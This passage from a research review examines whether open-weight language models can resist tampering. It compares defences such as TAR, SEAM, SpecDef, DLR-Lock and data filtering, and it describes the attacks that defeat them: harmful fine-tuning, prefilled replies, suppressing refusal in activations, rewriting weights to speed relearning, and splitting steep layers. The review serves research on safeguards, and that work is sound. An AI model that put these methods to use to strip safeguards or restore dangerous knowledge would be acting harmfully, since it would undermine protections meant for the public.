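Several of these defences were not designed to stop a full-strength attack. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful examples, and searched for the settings that made Booster and a version of TAR work best against it. They then searched again for attacks on the tuned defences.

Tuning the defences made them more effective against the weak attack. With Booster, harmfulness after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. With TAR, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuned defences also damaged general ability less in five of six cases. However, harmfulness after the full-strength attack was at least 0.82 with or without tuning.

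A weak attack of this kind resembles a customer's training data with a few harmful examples mixed in, so a tuned defence could be useful on a hosted fine-tuning service, or to a well-meaning developer who doesn't check their data. But an attacker who runs the model locally chooses how many steps to train and what share of the examples is harmful, so they can go outside the range where Booster works.

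Larger models were no safer. In a smaller trial with 30 search attempts per attack, one attack raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a harmfulness of 0.93 and the 8-billion-weight version to 0.83. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.81. A second attack gave nearly equal results for the two sizes. Neither large model had a special defence, so the trial didn't test whether defences work better on bigger models.

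### Measuring the whole attack

TamperBench looks at the model before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that a defence which holds for 400 steps is better than one that fails after 50, even if both end in the same place. They test a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and calculate

safety × ability

at each point, then combine the results into a single score for the whole attack. Safety here is the share of biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, so the test concerns dangerous knowledge more than refusal.

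The TAR model scored lowest of the eleven models compared, at 0.145. It was very safe by this measure, at 0.917, but its ability averaged 0.144, which is less than guessing should earn on most multiple-choice tests. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, as Hossain and colleagues observed. The LAT model scored 0.321, about the same as an undefended Llama model at 0.316. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, scored highest, at 0.358.

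Multiplying safety by ability suits a defence like TAR, which is meant to keep the model working. It would be unsuitable for SEAM, which is designed to make ability collapse during an attack. A fair test of a self-destructive model compares its ability before tampering with how harmful an attacker can make it while keeping that ability. TamperBench measures this, but its results don't include SEAM. They do include SDD, which relies on a similar idea and made little difference.

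In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen recent defences, tested six of them and concluded that their resistance mostly does not last if the attacker just keeps training.

### Tampering without training

All of these defences are designed to resist attackers who train the model, and they may do nothing against easier attacks. For example, SEAM's trap works through the gradient of harmful training, so it isn't triggered if the attacker tampers with the model without training it.

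*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, reported a test of this weakness on three models. Qwen3.5-9B represented ordinary current models, SafeLM-1.7B had received safety training from the start of its development, and a version of Llama-3.2-1B had a self-destructive safeguard. The researchers left the weights unchanged and used two methods to interfere with the models. One method was to control the system message and the start of the model's reply, and the other was to suppress refusal in the model's activations.

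Both kinds of interference substantially increased the share of harmful responses, including from the models with special safeguards. The tests covered only three small models, but the result follows from how the defences work. The same researchers recommend testing safeguards at the level of prompts, internal representations and weights before releasing a model. Some methods might work better in combination, such as recovery training against an inserted reply and a tamper-resistant method against fine-tuning, but an attacker would still need to find only one route that neither covers.

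### What this leaves unknown about reasoning models

Researchers developed and tested nearly all of these defences on chat models that answer directly. TAR's main results come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and SEAM's from the older Llama-2-7B. Some later tests used models that can reason before answering, but Cao and colleagues, for example, switched reasoning off in three of their Qwen3 models.

They tested one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but had to leave it out of their conclusions about behavior. After fine-tuning on general instructions without reasoning traces, it almost stopped reasoning, and in most runs fewer than 3% of its answers contained a finished trace. The team could not tell whether a change in compliance came from weaker refusal or from the missing trace. The model had also complied with 44% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the probe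 still separated harmful from harmless requests at the end of the prompt, as it did in the chat models.

An attacker who wants to keep the model's reasoning would have to avoid this side effect, which may make the attack harder. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from reasoning models, and many of the losses they measured exceed TamperBench's 10% limit. But a defence also has to protect the reasoning trace, which the attacker can read.

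Nobody has published a test of TAR or SEAM on a large reasoning model that checks both the trace and the answer after fine-tuning. When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. Those tests measured the model's capabilities and didn't check whether its refusals would survive.

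## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model that refuses to explain a dangerous subject still contains the explanation, and most of the attacks considered so far work by stopping the refusal. If the model never learned the subject, it will answer incorrectly even when it doesn't refuse. On a quiz with four choices per question, a model that answers every question without having learned the subject should score about 25% by guessing.

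If a model lacks the dangerous knowledge, no reasoning trace makes a correct answer likely unless the trace contains the missing facts. The model doesn't have to notice or recover from reasoning that someone else wrote. The attacker has to find the knowledge elsewhere and either train it into the model or put it in the prompt.

Data filtering keeps the model from learning a dangerous subject, while unlearning tries to remove the knowledge afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) compared filtering with methods applied after training and found that filtering held up far longer against fine-tuning.

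### Why unlearning comes undone

Unlearning would let a developer remove dangerous knowledge from an existing model instead of paying to train a new one. Researchers have tried cutting out parts of the network, adding noise to its activations and training it further with specially designed objectives. Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning undoes even the best of these methods within dozens of steps, as it does refusal training.

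O'Brien and colleagues explain this by citing earlier research, which found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them, and a little more fine-tuning brings them back. A model can therefore score low on a test after unlearning whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

Quick relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was hidden, though. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) taught a very small language model to sort news articles into four categories, then erased its ability to tell two of them apart. Its accuracy on those two fell from 92% to 53%, close to guessing. The model relearned the distinction in about 250 training updates, while a network with random weights had not learned it after 1,000. But a copy of the original language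 model that had never been taught to sort news needed only about 75 updates. The comparison isn't perfect, because that copy was also poor at the two categories the other model had kept, but it suggests that a model can learn a subject quickly without any leftover knowledge of it, just because it already knows a lot about language and related subjects, which is a problem for filtering too.

### Filtering 550 billion tokens

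O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Each model learned from 550 billion tokens, and the models differed mainly in what the team had filtered out of that data. The filters targeted biology that could bear on biological weapons. The team measured the models' knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions that biologists wrote about related subjects that are not themselves dangerous, as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

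The filter worked in two stages. For the first, another language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target subjects, which left a list of 6,178 terms after checking. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data, and more than 91% of documents passed this way with very little computation. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then selected which of the remaining documents to drop. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

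The strongest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In tests on labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of those on the target subjects, but around half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The harmless share was probably much higher in the real training data. A version that removed a document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to be on a target subject removed 0.94%.

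A model could also score 46% on the public quiz by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter versions. One left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The other hid the choices and measured the probability the model gave each answer separately. Guessing scores about 25% on both.

| Filter | Target biology, with choices | Target biology, choices hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
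|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the choices were hidden and about ten points better than guessing when the choices were shown, perhaps because they could still rule out implausible ones. Removing a twelfth of the documents hardly changed their general scores. The drop on the target questions looks modest partly because the unfiltered model was weak. The team had the resources to train it only until it passed 50% on the standard version of the quiz, and acknowledges that the model can't compete with other open models of its size.

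### Ten thousand steps of retraining

To test whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge, the team fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The filtered models gained much less knowledge than the others. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training, which included circuit breaking (also known as Representation Rerouting).

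Fine-tuning on general text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover. Filtering was the weaker safeguard in one case, when O'Brien and colleagues interfered with the models' activations. The filtered models then did surprisingly well on questions with visible answer choices. The same interference failed when the choices were hidden, so the researchers suspect that it taught the models how to take multiple-choice tests.

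*Deep Ignorance* does not consider 10,000 steps of fine-tuning a lot. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could continue for thousands more at little extra cost. The paper is more hopeful that a shortage of good training material will hold attackers back. The quiz and its accompanying papers cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to put together. Casper and colleagues, whose paper has the same two lead authors, say it is unclear whether this shortage is much of an obstacle. An attacker would also have to overcome it only once, because he could then share the retrained model.

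Filtering also seems to work only for certain things. Other teams have filtered out toxic text or examples of harmful compliance, and their models sometimes became easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents but can become rude or obliging without any particular document. They also tried adding false information by having a model rewrite the biology papers with errors, but this did not improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

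### The same models with rewritten weights

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues tested two of the released models again, the unfiltered one and the one that had used only the word list. Before fine-tuning, they rewrote some of the weights in a way that left the models' answers unchanged. A toy model shows how this is possible. Suppose it multiplies its input x by two weights:

output = a × b × x

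A model that multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b, outputs 12x whether a = 2 and b = 6 or a = 12 and b = 1. But raising b by 0.1 adds 0.2x to the output in the first version and 1.2x in the second. Two models can therefore behave identically and still learn at different speeds. Large language models contain many pairs of weights where one can be raised and the other lowered in this way without changing the output.

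Rosati and colleagues used it to speed up the filtered model and slow down the unfiltered one. They then trained every version for 293 updates on 1,173 of the quiz questions and kept 100 others for testing. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
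| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, rewriting erased the unfiltered model's ten-point lead. On the new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, rewriting cut the lead by about three-fifths, to six points. With only 100 questions, a six-point difference could easily be chance, so the test can't show whether filtering still had any effect. The slowed unfiltered model casts just as much doubt on the original result, because it scored below the ordinary filtered model even though no documents had been removed from its training data.

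Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can rewrite the weights, but their experiment is too small to establish that. The original attacks ran for up to 34 times as many steps and trained the models on scientific text, whereas the re-test trained them on quiz questions. A model trained on the quiz can also improve by learning its shortcuts. The re-test drew on 1,273 questions, more than either cleaned version contains, so it must have included some that O'Brien and colleagues had rejected. The ordinary filtered model scored 45.3%, about what it would have scored by always choosing the longest answer. The slowed unfiltered model scored 42.7% at the end, although O'Brien and colleagues had measured the same model at over 50% on the full quiz before any attack. After such a short run, the results probably reflect how fast each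 model adapted to the quiz as well as what it knew.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, also matters. Rosati and colleagues used plain gradient descent, which scales the gradient by the same factor for every weight. Many people fine-tune with optimisers that adjust the step for each weight, and rewriting could affect those differently. Rosati and colleagues say that other optimisers need their own analysis.

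The re-test does expose a gap in the original experiments, which measured resistance only for the weights as released. An attacker can rewrite those weights in a single pass, without extra data or training, so 10,000 steps can't be taken as the minimum effort an attack needs. Rosati and colleagues ran the test to illustrate a theorem about guarantees, and they accept that filtering can still be useful without a guarantee. To find out how much of filtering's advantage survives, researchers could repeat the original 10,000-step attack on a rewritten copy of the filtered model, using several optimisers and hiding the quiz choices.

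### Supplying what the model doesn't know

An attacker may not need to train the model if they can supply the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary, even though filtering had removed the facts from the models themselves.

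Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, and the combination also did better than either defence alone against several other attacks. But circuit breaking is applied after training, so fine-tuning can undo it. When the team fine-tuned the models and also supplied the summaries, every combination of defences failed. On a hosted service, a filtered model's ability to use material it is given can be useful, because the company could supply sensitive material only when the model is working for customers it trusts.

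O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little because someone who can find the right passage could read it himself. This is convincing when one passage contains the whole answer, but less so when someone must find, understand and combine material from many sources, which is work people increasingly give to reasoning models with search tools. In an OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that web browsing substantially improves models' scores on tests of biological risk.

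A model that lacks dangerous knowledge might still be worse at searching for it. Human experts find answers in their field more easily than other people because they know what to look for and which sources to trust, and the same could be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. A useful experiment would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tools and compare them on long, realistic tasks.

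A model with strong reasoning might also work out some of the missing knowledge without looking anything up. A filter removes documents about a subject, but the general biology and chemistry behind it stay in the training data because ordinary users need them. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can infer general facts from hints scattered across their training data, but leave open whether dangerous abilities could emerge from harmless documents in practice. Reasoning should help most with conclusions that follow from known principles, and least with practical know-how or facts that somebody had to discover in a laboratory.

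*Deep Ignorance* can't settle this, because its models were small and weren't trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights. Casper and colleagues add that larger models, which learn more from each document, may need more thorough filtering. In that case, the 2% of target documents that the word list missed could matter more than they did in a model with 6.9 billion weights.

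### Half the biology data in gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but far less thoroughly. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company reused a GPT-4o filter aimed mainly at hazardous biosecurity material and cut the text from several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To test the effect of the halving, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with about the same general ability that had been trained on the full datasets. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort the scores. The two models then did about equally well on biology.

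This result is better evidence about halving the data than about filtering in general, though Casper and colleagues cite it as a case in which filtering was ineffective. If a fact appeared in, say, 1,000 documents, about 500 would remain, which is plenty for a large model to learn from. The two models may also differ in other ways that affect their knowledge of biology. Wallace and colleagues say only that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They also see some good news, since an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on the biology text that OpenAI left out.

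Outsiders can rarely make even this comparison. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI published more useful figures in October 2026, when it announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) summarises the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising with further training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the increase to security-related text in the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

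Moonshot then measured how often different models could write a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in real software. The figures appear in Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026):

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
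| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The new model still improved on its predecessor by 48 points, about a sixth less than the 57 points it would have gained without the removal.

The test is Moonshot's own, but the low figure for K3 has some outside support. K3 scored 32% on a similar test run by government testers, according to TechInformed. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have been weak at hacking because it learned largely from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, which block advanced hacking requests. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's outputs in this way. If The Decoder's explanation is right, K3's training data was in effect filtered by accident, and the gap in its knowledge lasted only until Moonshot trained it further.

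Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so, unlike *Deep Ignorance*, Moonshot's experiment removed data only from the later stages of training. It started with a model that could already solve a third of the tasks. A developer that filtered from the beginning might do better. Moonshot's filter may also have missed a lot of relevant material, or ordinary programming practice may teach most of what a hacker needs. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

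The last one is plausible because attack and defence overlap. An engineer who wants to fix a flaw has to find it first, and often has to show that an attacker could exploit it before anyone will treat the repair as urgent. Whether this work is an attack depends on who owns the software and what happens next, and a filter can't determine either from the training documents. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, for instance by checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

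A developer could filter more aggressively and remove much of what a model learns about how programs fail, but this would make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main things people want these models for. Few users would miss specialised virology, so biology is a much better candidate for filtering than computer security.

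## What a guarantee of tamper resistance would have to say

The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues attacked for 10,000 steps looked much less resistant after other researchers rewrote some of the weights. To rule out quicker attacks, a developer needs a proof rather than another experiment. Several teams have published proofs about tamper resistance, but the proofs differ widely in which attacks they cover and how they define an attacker's effort.

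### Tests, named attacks and budgets

Sometimes "guarantee" means only that a safeguard survived a list of tests. TamperBench, the test suite by Hossain and colleagues, includes nine attacks, and none of the 21 models tested withstood all of them. A model that did would have earned this kind of guarantee, but the guarantee would not cover attacks outside the suite. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have mainly tested fine-tuning, and that nobody has yet studied pruning, merging, compression or distillation as deliberate attacks on models trained to resist tampering. Test results are also hard to compare because some teams measure the attacker's effort in steps and others in tokens or computing time.

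A proof can replace testing for a specific attack that it names. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) describes DLR-Lock, a method that is meant to make any fine-tuning of a released model take more computing resources. Software that runs a model can discard each intermediate result after using it, but software that trains the model needs those results again because it calculates the gradient by working backwards through them. DLR-Lock exploits this difference by replacing certain blocks of the network with much deeper stacks of thin layers, which have about as many weights and compute nearly the same function but give training far more intermediate results to store.

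Sakamoto and colleagues proved that this multiplies the cost of fine-tuning by at least

constant × d / r

where d is the width of the model and r the width of the thin layers. The proof covers an attacker who uses ordinary gradient descent and stores every intermediate result. It also assumes that he needs as many training tokens as before, and it doesn't give the constant, so the formula can't be turned into a number of hours.

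A real attacker would probably save memory with the standard technique of recalculating intermediate results as needed, so the team measured that case on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model. Reaching the best result anyone got from the locked model took 4.8 times as many tokens as with the unlocked one, and each token took a third more computation, so the attack took 6.4 times as much computation in total. This figure is a measurement that the theorem doesn't cover.

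The most ambitious proofs cover every attack within a stated budget. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, derived one by adding random noise to every weight each time the model runs. The noisy model's safety score is an average over many nearby sets of weights, so a small shift in the weights can't change it much:

safety after ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(safety before) − distance / σ)

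Here σ is the size of the noise, and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. The bound holds for any training data, any optimiser and any number of steps.

The guarantee covers only very small changes to the weights, though. Qwen2.5-7B still handled at least 90% of harmful test requests safely with noise of 0.003 per weight. With these figures, the formula guarantees that this rate will stay above 50% only while the weights move less than about 0.0038 in total. An update that changed each of seven billion weights by one millionth would move them 0.084, about 22 times that limit. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose. It also applies only to the noisy model, and a local attacker has no reason to add the noise.

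Besides, a budget of distance doesn't limit an attacker's effort. He can move the weights as far as he likes in a single step.

### Hitting time and certificates

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proposed a definition that does measure effort. They describe an attack by the weights it trains, its optimiser, its step sizes and the way it draws examples. Its hitting time is

the smallest t for which harmful loss after t updates ≤ ε

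Harmful loss is the model's error on the examples the attacker wants it to learn, averaged over the randomness in the attack. If this loss never falls to the chosen threshold ε, the hitting time is infinite.

A certificate is a number B, calculated from the released model, for which

B ≤ hitting time of every attack in a stated family

If the family contains a single attack, the certificate applies only to that attack. If it contains more, B can't exceed the hitting time of the fastest one. A certificate of one update is worthless, because a model that starts above the threshold always needs at least one update to reach it.

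This definition favours the defender in two ways. It counts only the updates made after the attacker has finished preparing the model, so a certificate has to either state separately the resources preparation requires or include the prepared versions in its family. It also averages the loss over runs, while an attacker can repeat a run with different random seeds and keep the best result.

A model with two weights shows why B can't depend on the model's answers alone. Suppose the model outputs a × b, the attacker wants an output of 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Gradient descent with a small step size η changes the output in its first update by approximately

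η × (1 − ab) × (a² + b²)

The pairs (0.1, 0.1) and (1, 0.01) both output 0.01, so nobody could tell them apart by asking the model questions. But a² + b² is 0.02 for the first pair and about 1 for the second, so the second learns about 50 times faster at the start.

The hitting times differ by less than that. With a step size of 0.1, the pair (1, 0.01) needs 15 updates to bring the output above 0.9, and the pair (0.1, 0.1) needs 34, because the slow pair speeds up as its weights grow. Measuring how fast a model starts to learn therefore doesn't certify tamper resistance either, since the speed can change during the attack.

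An attacker who receives the slow pair can replace it with the fast one before training, since the two give the same output. A certificate that accounts for this has to hold for the fastest equivalent version he can reach. In this example it can't guarantee more than 15 updates, and other pairs with the same product would lower that limit further.

### Why missing information is not enough

Data filtering suggests a natural way to calculate a certificate. If the weights contain no information about the dangerous documents, relearning them might have to be slow. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

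I(documents; weights) = H(documents) − H(documents | weights)

H stands for uncertainty, and the vertical bar again means "given". Rosati and colleagues treat the harmful documents as a random sample, drawn independently of everything used in training. If a filter removes all of them, the mutual information is zero.

In their counterexample, a model should repeat its input x, which is either 1 or −1. The model outputs a × x, and the developer releases it with a = 0, having trained it on no examples of the task. It outputs zero for every input, so its outputs carry no information about the correct answers. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose gradient at a = 0 is −1. One update with a step size of 1 therefore sets a to 1, and the model then answers every input correctly. This shows that a certificate based on mutual information alone cannot guarantee that an attacker will need more than one update.

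The model learned quickly because it already received the right input and had the right structure, much as general knowledge can help a language model learn a subject that was filtered out of its training data.

A model with zero information about a task may also never learn it. If the output is a × b × x, the model outputs zero whether (a, b) is (0, 1) or (0, 0). Gradient descent learns the task in one update from (0, 1), but at (0, 0) the gradient is zero, so the weights never move and the hitting time is infinite. An attacker could still defeat this seemingly perfect defence by setting a and b to other values.

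In one of the October paper's experiments with small language models, the team built fourteen versions of a text classifier whose outputs carried no information about the right labels. At a fixed learning rate, the median relearning time ranged from one update to more than 500 across the versions. A suitably larger learning rate would have made all but one of the slow versions as fast as the fastest. In another experiment, rewriting a model's weights after unlearning cut its relearning time from 280 updates to 25 without changing any of its answers, though the team made that comparison only once.

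Filtering or unlearning may slow an attack in practice, but a guarantee also requires showing that the attacker can make only limited progress with each update.

### Steep curvature and small steps

Eight months earlier, a group with the same lead author had tried to limit that progress directly in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The group used curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. In a valley with steep sides, a long step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up on the other side.

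Suppose the loss is ½(Lx² + y²), so that L is the curvature in the x direction. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηL and y by 1 − η. x shrinks only if η is below 2/L, and above that limit it grows with every step. If L is 100, η has to be below 0.02, and halving y takes at least 35 steps. If L is 10,000, η has to be below 0.0002, and halving y takes about 3,500. High curvature in one direction therefore slows learning in the others. If the curvature is high enough, η has to be so small that updates have practically no effect at the precision computers use.

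The February paper's method, SpecDef, creates this steepness without changing the model's answers. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches some directions more than others. SpecDef multiplies a few of the largest stretches by a very large factor, then adds a layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. In a model with one number, this would mean replacing 3x with 30,000x divided by 10,000. The output stays the same, but a small change to either layer now has a very different effect than the same change to the original layer would have had.

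The procedure takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b. In the team's tests, even a factor of one billion changed scores on general benchmarks by at most about a point.

Rosati and colleagues proved a lower bound on the curvature that results. It grows in proportion to the enlarged stretch, multiplied by terms that depend on the neighbouring layers and how well their directions line up. They combined this with classical results on how training time depends on curvature. For the best method that uses only gradients, on a bowl-shaped loss, the number of steps is roughly

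√(2L × distance² / ε)

Here the distance is from the starting weights to the best ones, and ε is how far above the minimum the loss may remain. Quadrupling the curvature doubles the number of steps.

This isn't quite a certificate, although the paper describes it as provably slowing ordinary training. The classical formula gives a number of steps that is always enough. For some loss functions no gradient method can do much better, but that doesn't establish that a particular language model needs that many steps. The October paper makes the same distinction about its own formulas, which give a maximum length for an attack but no minimum.

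The experiments provide the missing evidence, at least for attackers who don't change the model's structure. With a factor of 10,000, every attempt to teach Llama-3.1-8B dangerous biology wrecked the model within about 13 steps, at all five learning rates. Optimisers designed to handle curvature also failed when the factor was large enough. Removing refusal was harder to prevent. At four of the five learning rates, some runs succeeded against a factor of 10,000 without wrecking the model, and only a factor of one million stopped every run.

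A factor that is too small can help the attacker. When the team applied a factor of 1,000 to gpt-oss-20b, one attack reached its target in about 16 steps, compared with 580 on the unprotected model, although at least one of the three runs also damaged the model. The example with two weights shows how this can happen. In that example, a² + b² sets the speed of learning and is also the curvature once the model reaches its target. Raising it makes each update more effective until the steps become too long to be stable.

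### The same defence at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues also re-tested ten earlier defences against relearning, at up to five learning rates each. The table shows four of their results as the average number of updates a model needed to score 60% on the public biology quiz. They stopped each run after 510 updates.

| Model | Lowest rate | 5 times higher | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
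|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* | Not reported | Not reported | Not reached | 126 |

A team that tested only the lowest rate could have reported that RepNoise and TAR withstood more than 500 updates. At ten times that rate, RepNoise lasted 30 updates and TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, lasted 66. Because an attacker can try several rates, only the smallest number in each row matters for a certificate. By that measure, relearning took about six times as many updates with TAR as with undefended Llama, but this was only 56 more updates.

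The filtered model did best, but the comparison isn't fair. It is a different model from Llama, and its unfiltered counterpart also failed to learn at the lowest rates. The models also started from different scores, with undefended Llama at 48%, the filtered model at 41% and TAR at 29%. A score of 60% on this quiz partly reflects test-taking shortcuts.

None of these figures is a lower bound, because a better choice of rate, optimiser or examples could reduce it again.

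### What it costs to undo SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows how the defence works. He can split each steep layer into k layers that share the stretch between them. If the largest stretch in the model is M, each of the new layers needs a stretch of only

M^(1/k)

A stretch of one million becomes 100 per layer when three layers share it, and 10 when six do. To split the stretch of each layer in an n-layer model among k layers, the attacker adds at most (k − 1) × n layers. The model's size grows linearly with k, while the stretch per layer falls very quickly.

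This attack also works against defences other than SpecDef. The team proved that, under common assumptions about a network's inputs and its other components, only the weight matrices can make curvature grow without limit. Any defence that slows training by raising curvature without limit therefore has to enlarge the weight matrices' stretches, which an attacker can divide up.

The defender gains less and less by raising the factor. If she squares it, the attacker has to double k, so the resources he needs grow only with the logarithm of her factor. On a model with 360 million weights and every layer defended, undoing factors of 100,000, one million and ten million took models about 4, 6 and 10 times as large as the defended one. At the largest factor, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 GB, which fits in the graphics memory of many gaming computers, and the time per update rose from 2.7 to 7.5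 seconds. The same expansion would be expensive for a model with a trillion weights, but the bill would still be a multiple of the one for ordinary fine-tuning.

The linear effort is also the most that an informed attacker needs, and he may need less. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef as published isn't secure, because he could merge the added layers back into their neighbours. Sakamoto and colleagues make the same objection to all defences that rely on simple rewritings of the weights, since an attacker who knows the pattern can detect and reverse it with negligible effort.

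A defender might hope to hide the steepness by creating it through training, so that there is no tidy pattern for an attacker to reverse. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with 29 strengths of the training penalty and three learning rates. Each run used gradient descent to search for weights that would keep the network's answers but make it hard to train further by gradient descent. Although such weights exist, none of the runs found them.

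DLR-Lock avoids the problem by relying on memory and computation instead of curvature. An attacker can still convert its thin layers back into ordinary blocks by training replacements to imitate them. The team found that this costs about as much as locking the model did. That is expensive for a single user, but if he shares the unlocked copy, nobody else has to pay. The lock also makes fine-tuning more expensive for everybody, including people who want the model to work better in their language.

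### What encryption promises

Encryption is the obvious model for a guarantee of this kind. A good cipher has to remain secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key, a rule called Kerckhoffs's principle. Its designers also state a work factor, the amount of work the best known attack takes. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an attacker making a billion billion guesses a second would need more than five trillion years on average to find it. CSS, the DVD cipher, used shorter keys with only about a trillion possible values.

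Even this doesn't prove that no faster attack exists. Cryptographers generally assume that certain problems are hard, and they can be wrong. But they state their assumptions openly, so anyone can test them, and a user can see what would follow if one failed.

Sakamoto and colleagues explicitly adopt Kerckhoffs's principle and assume the attacker knows exactly how they locked the model. But their defence has no secret key, because users must be able to run the model without asking permission. Unless some form of obfuscation could hide how the model works, the defence has to rely on the model's structure, which the attacker can inspect and change.

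The attacker's work also grows too slowly as the defense is strengthened. Each bit that a designer adds to a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none to the designer's, whereas squaring the factor in SpecDef only doubles the number of layers the attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues conclude that raising curvature can't lead to security guarantees, and suggest looking at tools such as hardware attestation and functional encryption. In functional encryption, a key lets its holder compute only one approved function of the encrypted data. Both tools would again rely on a secret that the user doesn't have.

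### What current bounds leave out

Even a perfect bound on fine-tuning would leave an attacker other ways to get what he wants:

- **Retraining and distillation.** Both SpecDef and DLR-Lock exclude attackers who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch or to train one on the protected model's outputs. Sakamoto and colleagues regard this as a ceiling on any lock, because no change to the weights can stop someone from building another model.
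- **Prefills and edited traces.** These attacks need no updates, so a hitting time doesn't describe them. Chen and colleagues extend their bound to small changes in the prompt, but they call that part heuristic. It covers only a small fraction of substitutions, such as a word with or without a space in front of it.
- **Changes to activations.** Suppressing the refusal direction needs no training either, so a limit on the speed of gradient descent doesn't apply.
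- **Supplied documents.** Relearning time doesn't matter if the attacker puts the missing facts in the prompt, and Casper and colleagues report that no existing safeguard against this also resists tampering.

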